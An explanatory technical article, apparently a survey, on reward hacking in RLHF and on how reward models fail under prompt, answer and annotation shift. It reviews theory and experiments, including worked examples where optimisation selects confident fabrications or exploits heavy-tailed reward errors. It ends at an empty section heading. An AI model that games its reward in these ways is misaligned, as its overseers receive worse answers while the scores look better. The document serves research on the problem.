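# Reward hacking under distribution shift: why reward models fail outside their training data, and whether multi-attribute scores help

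## Reward models, reward hacking and distribution shift

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how well people would like that answer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that follows training on text prediction. Text prediction gives a language model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but it does not make the model helpful, honest about its uncertainty or willing to refuse harmful requests, and these requirements are hard to write down as a formula. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, and the score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for a quality that nobody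 can measure directly on millions of answers.

Optimising a policy against a reward model tends to exploit the reward model's flaws. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training on that score pushes the policy towards apologising, whatever the user asked. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises because of a flaw in the reward model while true quality stalls or falls.

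Developers don't need a learned score when a program can verify the answer, as unit tests do for code. Open-ended requests offer no such check. As Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), many answers to them may be acceptable, and a rater can often say which of two answers is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one.

### Learning from comparisons

Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual construction: engineers copy an existing language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on the labelled pairs. The Bradley-Terry (BT) model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the labels. It sets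 the probability that people prefer answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The BT loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training then pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down about 2.7 times as hard, because the push is proportional to one minus the predicted probability. When the chosen answer leads by 3, the loss is only 0.05 and the push is weak.

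Training a reward model on comparisons determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to both scores in a pair leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. Researchers therefore usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. This accuracy covers only the kinds of answers that people collected and labelled, and scores for other kinds are extrapolations.

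### Two ways of optimising against the score

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. The policy generates answers to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers slightly more probable, over and over. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the objective in its common form:

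$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that model. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over answers the policy produces, so it is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

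Zhao derives the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of every answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. PPO only approximates this solution because nobody can list all possible answers, but the formula shows how errors in the reward model carry over to the policy. If one answer scores two points above another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, when $\lambda = 1$, and by a factor of about 55 when $\lambda = 0.5$. The factor is the same whether the two points reflect real quality or a mistake in the reward model.

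Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes $n$ answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This too shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting model, and researchers commonly compute the distance as

$$\mathrm{KL}_{BoN} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with the natural logarithm. One sample gives 0, sixteen give 1.8, and 405 give almost exactly 5, which is why Zhang and colleagues vary $n$ from 1 to 405 to cover the range from 0 to 5. Distance gets expensive quickly: a KL of 10 takes some 60,000 samples per prompt.

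The formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, disprove the equality using a model with two equally likely answers. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close to the true KL when each answer is so improbable that the $n$ samples rarely repeat. This is roughly true of long free-form answers, but less so of short factual ones.

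### Measuring reward hacking with a gold model

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of true quality that is independent of the proxy. Tracking quality throughout optimisation would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model instead. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy by PPO or best-of-n, using only the proxy's score, and scored the resulting answers with both models.

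As KL divergence increases, the proxy and gold scores at first rise together. The proxy score then keeps rising while the gold score levels off and, in Gao and colleagues' runs, eventually falls. This measured pattern is called over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

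Whether true reward rises before it falls depends on which answers the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a case small enough to compute exactly, with five possible answers and a starting true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, bad answers. Mild optimisation against it raises the true reward to about 0.67, because the overrated answers are still too rare to matter much. Stronger optimisation makes them common enough to matter, and the true reward drops to about 0.40. A different proxy makes its largest error on an answer that is already common, and optimising against it lowers the true reward from the start.

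Reward hacking can also occur without a fall in the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, a proxy tied to surface features of the text such as length rose from -0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward oscillated around zero. Anyone watching only the proxy would have thought the model was steadily improving.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using a model as the gold standard. Human annotators sometimes pick an answer that only appears to do what they want, and this error cannot show up when the gold model's labels are true by definition. Reward models also tend to resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy share a flaw, a policy can exploit it and both curves will rise. The gap between the curves is therefore best read as evidence of disagreement between the two models, which often but not always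 means a loss of quality.

### New prompts, new answers, new labels

Machine-learning researchers call test data in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. For a reward model, "OOD" is ambiguous because each training example contains a prompt, a pair of answers, and a label from someone who judged the answers, and any one of these can change while the other two stay the same.

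Prompt shift means that users ask about subjects, or ask in ways, that the training prompts did not cover. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) isolates it fairly cleanly by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same annotators judging both. Zhang and colleagues also use "OOD" to mean prompt shift, and they take the prompts for PPO and best-of-n from a different dataset than the reward model's training prompts. However, their gold model was trained on that other dataset too, so the preferences behind the gold score also differ from those behind the proxy.

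Answer shift occurs when a reward model scores unfamiliar answers to familiar prompts. The 2024 study produces it by keeping the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset and generating new answers, some with a standard Llama 3 model and some with a preference-optimised version. GPT-4 then labels the new pairs under the original dataset's protocol. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) separates the two shifts more crudely, by translating only the prompts or only the answers from English into French, Spanish and German.

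Optimisation causes answer shift by itself, which affects how to interpret any experiment labelled "in-distribution". The reward model's training pairs came from earlier models, while the policy changes with each update. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, the reward model always has to score the current policy's answers. Zhao describes the problem as a gap between two averages of the same prediction error, one over answers from the distribution that supplied the comparisons and one over answers from the optimised policy. Held-out accuracy estimates only the first, and the gap remains even when the prompts match perfectly.

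Gao and colleagues drew the prompts for training and optimisation from one pool and used a single gold model to supply every label. The gold score still fell, so neither unfamiliar prompts nor a change of judge can explain the drop. They expect the main cause to be that the policy's answers fall outside the range on which the proxy learned its scores. They give length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the proxy will have learned that longer is better without limit, and the policy will produce answers so long that this is no longer true. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

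Annotation shift occurs when different people label the data, or when the labelling criteria change. The same two answers to the same prompt can then receive the opposite label. Zhao gives the example of a medical question with two answers, one cautious and the other shorter but missing an important caveat. A label favouring the cautious answer does not show how the rater weighed caution against brevity, and another rater may weigh them differently. Annotators disagree so much even within a single dataset that Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for several older preference test sets at between 60 and 70%. A low score on a new dataset may therefore mean that the reward model failed to generalise, or that it correctly learned the preferences of one group and was tested on those of another.

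In the general theory of distribution shift, new prompts and new answers are both covariate shift, because the inputs change while the scoring rule stays the same. New annotation criteria change the rule itself, which is concept shift. Training on more varied prompts and answers can in principle repair covariate shift, but it cannot settle which of two conflicting sets of raters a reward model should follow.

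The most common test of generalisation is to train a reward model on one preference dataset and measure its accuracy on another, which does not separate the effects of different kinds of shift. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests and acknowledges that its datasets may differ at once in prompts, in the style and source of the answers, in annotation protocol and in the preferences behind the labels. It also acknowledges that its results cannot show how much each difference contributes to the failures.

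### Attribute ratings

A comparison records which answer won and nothing about why. Some datasets hold more detail: annotators rate every answer separately on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A multi-attribute reward model predicts these ratings by regression. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of $K$ ratings for an answer and $R(x,y)$ the list of predictions, training minimises the squared error

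$$\mathcal{L}_{attr} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| R(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\|_2^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences over the attributes, averaged over the dataset. Take an answer that annotators rated 3, 4, 4, 2 and 1 on the five attributes just named, and a model that predicts 3, 2, 4, 2 and 2. The correctness prediction is off by two and the verbosity prediction by one, and the loss is 4 + 1 = 5. Unlike the BT loss, this one needs no second answer to compare with, and it ties the predictions to a fixed scale.

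Attribute ratings are meant to make reward hacking harder. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on chosen and rejected answers stays biased and misses finer differences in quality. They argue that when the score includes several attributes, a policy cannot reach the highest score by improving helpfulness alone and neglecting the rest. How far this holds depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the separate predictions into the single number that PPO or best-of-n requires. Under a plain average, one extra point of helpfulness cancels one lost point of correctness, so a policy can still make up for less correct answers by making them more helpful. Attribute ratings are also harder to collect than comparisons, and a model trained on few of them may predict badly.

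According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work tested remedies for reward hacking mostly on prompts from the reward model's own training distribution. That leaves open whether robustness within that distribution carries over to other prompts, answers and annotators, and whether attribute ratings help it carry over. Zhang and colleagues think attribute ratings do help, and their argument relies largely on SMORM, a reward model that learns from comparisons and attribute ratings in one shared network.

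## Theory: why accuracy on the training distribution gives no guarantee under optimisation

A reward model can score almost every ordinary answer correctly and still be unsafe to optimise against, because optimisation makes the highest-scoring kind of answer more common, however rare it was at first.

### A rare flaw in an accurate reward model

Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and the starting policy writes three kinds of answer. Just under half have a quality of 0.7, just under half have a quality of 0.9, and one in a thousand has a quality of 0, perhaps a confident fabrication with an invented source. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the fabrication 1, its highest score.

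A held-out test of 1,000 sampled answers contains about one fabrication on average, and 37% of such tests contain none. The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.001. On a test of answer pairs, the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Best-of-n returns a fabrication whenever the $n$ samples include one. If each sample has a 0.001 probability of being a fabrication, this happens on 33% of prompts at $n = 405$, the top of Zhang and colleagues' range, because $1 - 0.999^{405} = 0.33$. If the probability were 0.01, it would happen on 98% of prompts.

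| Answers sampled per prompt | Prompts that receive a fabrication | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 405 | 33% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The example reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. With up to about 16 samples, selection mostly replaces 0.7 answers with 0.9 answers. With more, it mainly finds fabrications.

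Common errors can also do this kind of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that acts over many steps and has a final goal worth a large reward $M$. The proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate state that helps the agent reach that goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must go many steps without reward, whereas staying at the intermediate state earns an average of $M/20$ per step. Staying there earns more under the proxy, so the proxy's optimal policy never pursues the goal.

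### Low error and high regret

Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. In the example, a policy that fully maximises the proxy writes only fabrications, so its regret is 0.9 even though the reward model's mean squared error is 0.001. Fluri and colleagues (2024) call this gap an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are data distributions on which a reward model reaches that level and still permits a policy with high regret.

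A calculation shows how both can be true. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error and $p$ the probability of some answer under the data distribution. That answer contributes $p$ times its squared error to the mean, so its error cannot exceed $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$. If $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest answer, the policy that maximises the proxy has regret of at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/p_{\min}}$. To guarantee regret below 0.1 in the example, the mean squared error would have to be under 0.0000025, about 400 times lower than it is.

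No developer can obtain this guarantee for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model writes), there are about $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so some of them must have a probability below $10^{-450}$. No dataset could establish an error that small. At any average error a developer can achieve, the reward model can still completely misjudge kinds of answer whose probability is below that error.

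### What a KL penalty repairs

Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when training penalises distance from the starting policy. In the example, the penalty works if its coefficient $\lambda$ is well chosen. With rewards on the 0-to-1 scale and $\lambda = 0.05$, the exact optimum produces fabrications 1.4% of the time and has a true reward of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the starting policy. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the optimum produces fabrications 98% of the time and the true reward falls to 0.02. The right coefficient depends on how rare the flaw is and how far the reward model overrates it, and a held-out test with at most one fabrication gives little information about either.

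In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when the penalty can work in principle. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and look at how quickly large values become rare. The probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while its true quality is no better. It does this by very occasionally producing enormously overrated answers. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ under the starting policy is $1/t^3$. A policy that exceeds 1,000 once in every thousand answers raises its average reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. A higher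 threshold, exceeded proportionally less often, gives the same gain with even less KL divergence.

Light-tailed errors rule this out. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises expected true quality without bound. The proof depends heavily on independence, which they acknowledge real reward models seem to violate. They sketch a case in which the proxy errs only on answers of middling quality and is right on average at every quality level. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large errors, so strong selection keeps choosing middling answers. They suspect that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

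### Lower bounds on the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers accept a proxy because it correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. In one of its simulations, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed correlates with short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But a policy that maximises average speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

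Their theorem limits how much true reward such a policy can lose. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the changes in the two rewards, each in units of its own standard deviation under that policy. For language models that answer a single prompt, the result is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - 1\right]$$

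with $\chi^2$ also averaged over prompts. Like KL, the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures distance from the starting policy, but it grows with the probability ratio itself where KL grows only with its logarithm. It therefore reacts much more strongly when a policy makes a very rare answer common. In the fabrication example, best-of-405 has a KL of 2.1 and a $\chi^2$ of 111.

The correlation in that example is 0.95. At 16 samples the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.71 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 0.84. At 405 samples it guarantees only that the loss is no greater than 1.99, and the actual loss is 1.93. So if $\rho$ is known, the bound distinguishes the useful amount of optimisation from the harmful one. A developer who estimated $\rho$ from 1,000 answers that contained no fabrication would get exactly 1, so the penalty term would vanish and every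 gain in proxy reward would look like a real gain.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound a related quantity, the gap between the objective a developer measures during RLHF and the one the developer cares about. The developer samples $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, scores them between 0 and 1 with the reward model, and subtracts a KL penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no larger than

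$$(1+2\lambda\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right) \;+\; C\sqrt{L} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell-\ell^{\tau}|$$

The first term is sampling error. For 1,000 prompts with four answers each and 95% confidence, the expression in the large brackets is 0.07, and it shrinks with more sampling.

The last term comes from clipping. Developers estimate KL from the log-ratio $\ell = \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ of each sampled answer, and they often clip values beyond $\pm\tau$ (written $\ell^{\tau}$) because a few extreme ones can destabilise training. A low threshold reduces this noise but distorts the objective, and more sampling doesn't remove the distortion. Tang and colleagues derive a compromise in which the share of clipped answers is twice the bracket, or 14% with the numbers above.

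Reward shift is the middle term, $C\sqrt{L}$. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and the coverage coefficient $C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ measures how far the policy's prompts and answers have moved from that distribution. In the fabrication example at 405 samples, $\sqrt{L}$ is 0.032 and $C$ is 10.6, so the bound is 0.33, almost exactly the amount by which the proxy overstates true reward. In other cases the bound is far too loose to help. When no two answers tie, best-of-405 has a coverage coefficient of about 14, so the bound exceeds 1, the full width of the reward scale, once the root-mean-square error is above 0.07.

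The coefficient $C$ is at most the product of one factor for prompt shift and one for answer shift, so a developer can in principle tell which of the two is amplifying the error. Annotation shift has no separate factor because the bound assumes a single target reward, so labels from people with other preferences count as error in $L$. If the policy produces answers that have zero probability under the training distribution, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

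The bound implies that more preference labels can lower $L$, and that labels on answers close to the policy's current output lower $C$. If half the labelled answers in the example came from best-of-405, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 167 fabrications instead of one, and $C$ would drop from 10.6 to 1.2. Tang and colleagues do not derive how many labels to collect, and $L$ is hard to check because pairwise preferences do not determine the true reward.

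### Proxies that leave attributes out

The arguments so far assume a reward model that measures the right thing with some error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead studies a proxy that measures some attributes perfectly and ignores others. Its result is the best theoretical reason to expect that covering more attributes will help.

In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. A machine receives a fixed proxy that rewards only some of the attributes and optimises it as far as the resource limit allows. If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy rewards.

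Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimising revenue alone gives a total utility of 10, optimising two attributes gives 14.1, three gives 17.3 and all four gives 20.

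The main theorem reaches a worse result because it lets omitted attributes fall much further. It gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, and pushing the world far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for such a state to be undesirable. Under these conditions, a proxy that includes four of five attributes fails in the limit, as does a proxy that includes only one.

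The theorem therefore supports covering every attribute more directly than it supports covering more of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a result for proxies that can hold only a few attributes, which is closer to the position of someone designing attribute ratings. They show that such a proxy should hold the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in utility per unit of resource spent. Small improvements in the proxy then also improve true utility, as long as the machine wastes no resources. In the recommender example, the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. As optimisation makes these plentiful, other attributes overtake them in sensitivity, and the designer has to revise the proxy. The designer could instead forbid any change in the omitted attributes, but this is difficult when nobody has listed them.

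Attribute ratings for language models fit these assumptions only partly. More verbosity is not always better. An answer can often become more correct and more coherent at once, so the trade-offs may not take effect until optimisation is strong. The theorem also assumes that the proxy measures its attributes without error, whereas a multi-attribute reward model predicts them and can be wrong about each.

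Suppose the reward model in the fabrication example predicts five attributes and averages them, and a fabrication scores 0 for correctness and 1 for everything else. Its average is 0.8, below the best sound answers at 0.9, so best-of-n no longer selects it over them. If correctness carries only 5% of the weight, the fabrication scores 0.95 and ranks above them again. It also ranks above them if its correctness score is wrongly high like the others, which seems more likely when all the predictions come from one shared network, as in SMORM. Extra attributes help when the flaw lowers the score on at least one of them and the aggregation rule gives that attribute enough weight.

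Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a different approach to what the proxy leaves out. They do not try to list the missing attributes. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the starting policy, and choose the policy whose worst result across all of them is best. This max-min problem has a closed form:

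$$\max_\pi\;\; \rho\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

The expression is also a tighter lower bound on $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. In the fabrication example, it gives the exact changes, +0.84 at 16 samples and -1.93 at 405. It still requires a value for $\rho$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return.

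One variant of their method resembles multi-attribute reward modelling. It assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and it guards against the worst weights consistent with the correlation. Knowing the features makes the policy less cautious and shows which features it is vulnerable on. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy covered infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly restrictions changed, while the true reward also included political cost. When Liu and colleagues evaluated policies using features missing from the proxy, the variant performed worse, but the performance of the general method, which assumes no feature list, barely changed. The feature list therefore improved robustness to wrong weights on the listed features, but not to missing features. Liu and colleagues could not test the variant on language models because their language-model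 task had only one reward feature.

### Worst cases and ordinary training

These results differ in how much they imply about a typical training run. Fluri and colleagues' mismatch result and Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail theorem show that a bad policy exists, but training may not find it. The bounds by Laidlaw, Tang and Liu and their colleagues hold for every policy that meets their assumptions, so they must allow for the worst one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to any optimiser, but only in the limit of complete optimisation, which a KL penalty or early stopping is meant to prevent. None of the theorems estimates how often reward hacking occurs.

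Kwa and colleagues think their own worst case is an unlikely outcome of ordinary KL-penalised training, in which proxy reward and KL would probably grow together. They also checked whether real reward models have the heavy tails that the worst case requires. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A direct search for overrated sequences found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one for 1% of answers would add 13 units of KL and raise the average reward by about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light tails do not protect against errors that depend on the quality of the answer.

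Laidlaw and colleagues' training runs give more direct evidence. In their language-model experiment, which used a gold model, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2. With the best coefficient, a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.9, with less variation between runs. Using a penalty mattered far more than which of the two was used. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient using the true reward, which a developer with only the proxy cannot do. Liu and colleagues' max-min policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their true rewards were competitive. Both groups used tasks already known to produce reward hacking, so their results show how well the remedies work when reward hacking occurs, not how common it is.

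## Tests on other preference datasets

The theorems don't establish how reward models behave on unfamiliar data in practice. The easiest way to find out is to measure a reward model's accuracy on another preference dataset, which doesn't require optimising a policy. Zhang and colleagues tested SMORM this way on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Such tests usually mix several kinds of shift, but two earlier experiments changed prompts and answers separately.

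### Translated prompts and translated answers

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on human comparisons of English summaries, a kind of data it had seen in training. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both, and averaged the results over three languages.

| Source texts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
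| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers cost 6.6 percentage points and unfamiliar prompts only 2.

The last column compares accuracy with confidence, the probability that the BT formula gives to the higher-scoring answer. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. To compute the calibration error, LeVine and colleagues sorted pairs into ten confidence bands and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by the number of pairs in it. Translating the summaries made calibration worse, while translating the source texts slightly improved it.

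To vary the size of the shift, they also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at random. Light corruption reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. Under heavy corruption, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. But a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell which text is better. If it gives two pieces of gibberish nearly equal scores, its confidence is about 50%, and it is right about half the time. LeVine and colleagues also doubt that the original labels still apply to such text. The translations resembled the 15% corruption level, where the model is overconfident, so low confidence is a poor warning sign for answers that are only somewhat unfamiliar.

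Even completely random source texts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. If a model can still pick the preferred summary when the source is unreadable, its scores must depend largely on the summary alone. That would explain why prompt shift lowered accuracy so little here, but it also suggests that the model would fail to detect a fluent summary of the wrong article.

They then tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using the quantity $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, which rises as the two scores fall. Given one translated and one untranslated example, the measure distinguished them 73% of the time when the summaries were translated and 63% when the source texts were, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is probably weak partly because the measure depends on the absolute level of the scores, which the BT loss leaves undetermined.

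All of this comes from a single reward model, and machine translation can introduce mistakes that change which summary is better.

### Unseen prompts and unseen answer models

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separated the two shifts without damaging any text. They took UltraFeedback, whose answers come from 17 language models, and generated more answers with four other models. ArmoRM, itself a multi-attribute reward model, served as the gold model and labelled all the data, so there was no annotation shift. The researchers trained reward models on 51,200 pairs and built four test sets, one for each combination of seen or unseen prompts and seen or unseen answer models.

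They report Kendall's $\tau$ on the three test sets with unseen prompts, unseen answer models, or both. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On unseen prompts with familiar answer models, a reward model trained with the plain BT loss reached a $\tau$ of 0.705 against the gold ranking. On the same prompts with unfamiliar answer models, $\tau$ dropped to 0.587. If there are no ties, these values correspond to agreement on 85% and 79% of pairs, a fall of six points that is close to LeVine and colleagues' 6.6. When the answer models were unfamiliar, $\tau$ was about the same whether or not the prompts were also new.

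The six points may not all be due to a failure to generalise. The four new models are all small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so their answers may be closer in quality than those of the original 17, and answers of similar quality are harder to rank.

Hong and colleagues trace the failure to how the network computes its score. The score is the dot product of a weight vector $W$ and the final hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer in the network's last layer:

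$$r(x,y) = W^\top h(x,y) = \|W\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of $W$ stayed near 1 throughout training. Training therefore widened the score gap by changing the hidden states, and the distance between the states of chosen and rejected answers grew steadily and became more uneven across pairs. The lengths $\|h\|$ also covered different ranges on the training data and on the unseen test sets. Hong and colleagues conclude that excessive dispersion of these lengths is the main reason why reward models generalise badly.

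Hong and colleagues tested this with losses that should increase or reduce the dispersion. A loss that pushes scores further apart lowered accuracy, as predicted. A hinge loss, which stops pushing once the gap is wide enough, sometimes beat the plain BT loss on answers from unfamiliar models. But dividing the scores by their magnitude, which should remove the dispersion most directly, gave worse results on every test set. They take this to mean that the length of the hidden state also carries useful information. An equally plausible reading is that dispersion accompanies poor generalisation but isn't its main cause.

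Their own remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty on the average score in each training batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) + r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2$$

If one pair in a batch scores 9 and 1 and the other scores -1 and -1, the average is 2 and the penalty is 4. If both pairs score 9 and -9, there is no penalty, so it does not limit the gap within a pair. Over many random batches, the penalty discourages some prompts from receiving much higher scores overall than others, which the BT loss allows. Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as pulling each answer back in proportion to its own score, but under this formula the pull is the same for every answer in the batch.

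BSR agreed best with the gold model on all four test sets, and within each model family its lead over the plain BT loss grew with model size. The gain is less clear on RM-Bench, another team's benchmark in which paired responses often differ only subtly. With the strongest penalty, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 55.7% on the hard pairs, compared with 47.8% for a plain BT model. On the easy pairs, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues argue that hard pairs matter more, because RM-Bench's developers found that accuracy on them best predicts the quality of the resulting policy. The plain BT model was a published model trained by another team, so differences in training may account for part of the change.

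### Transfer between six datasets

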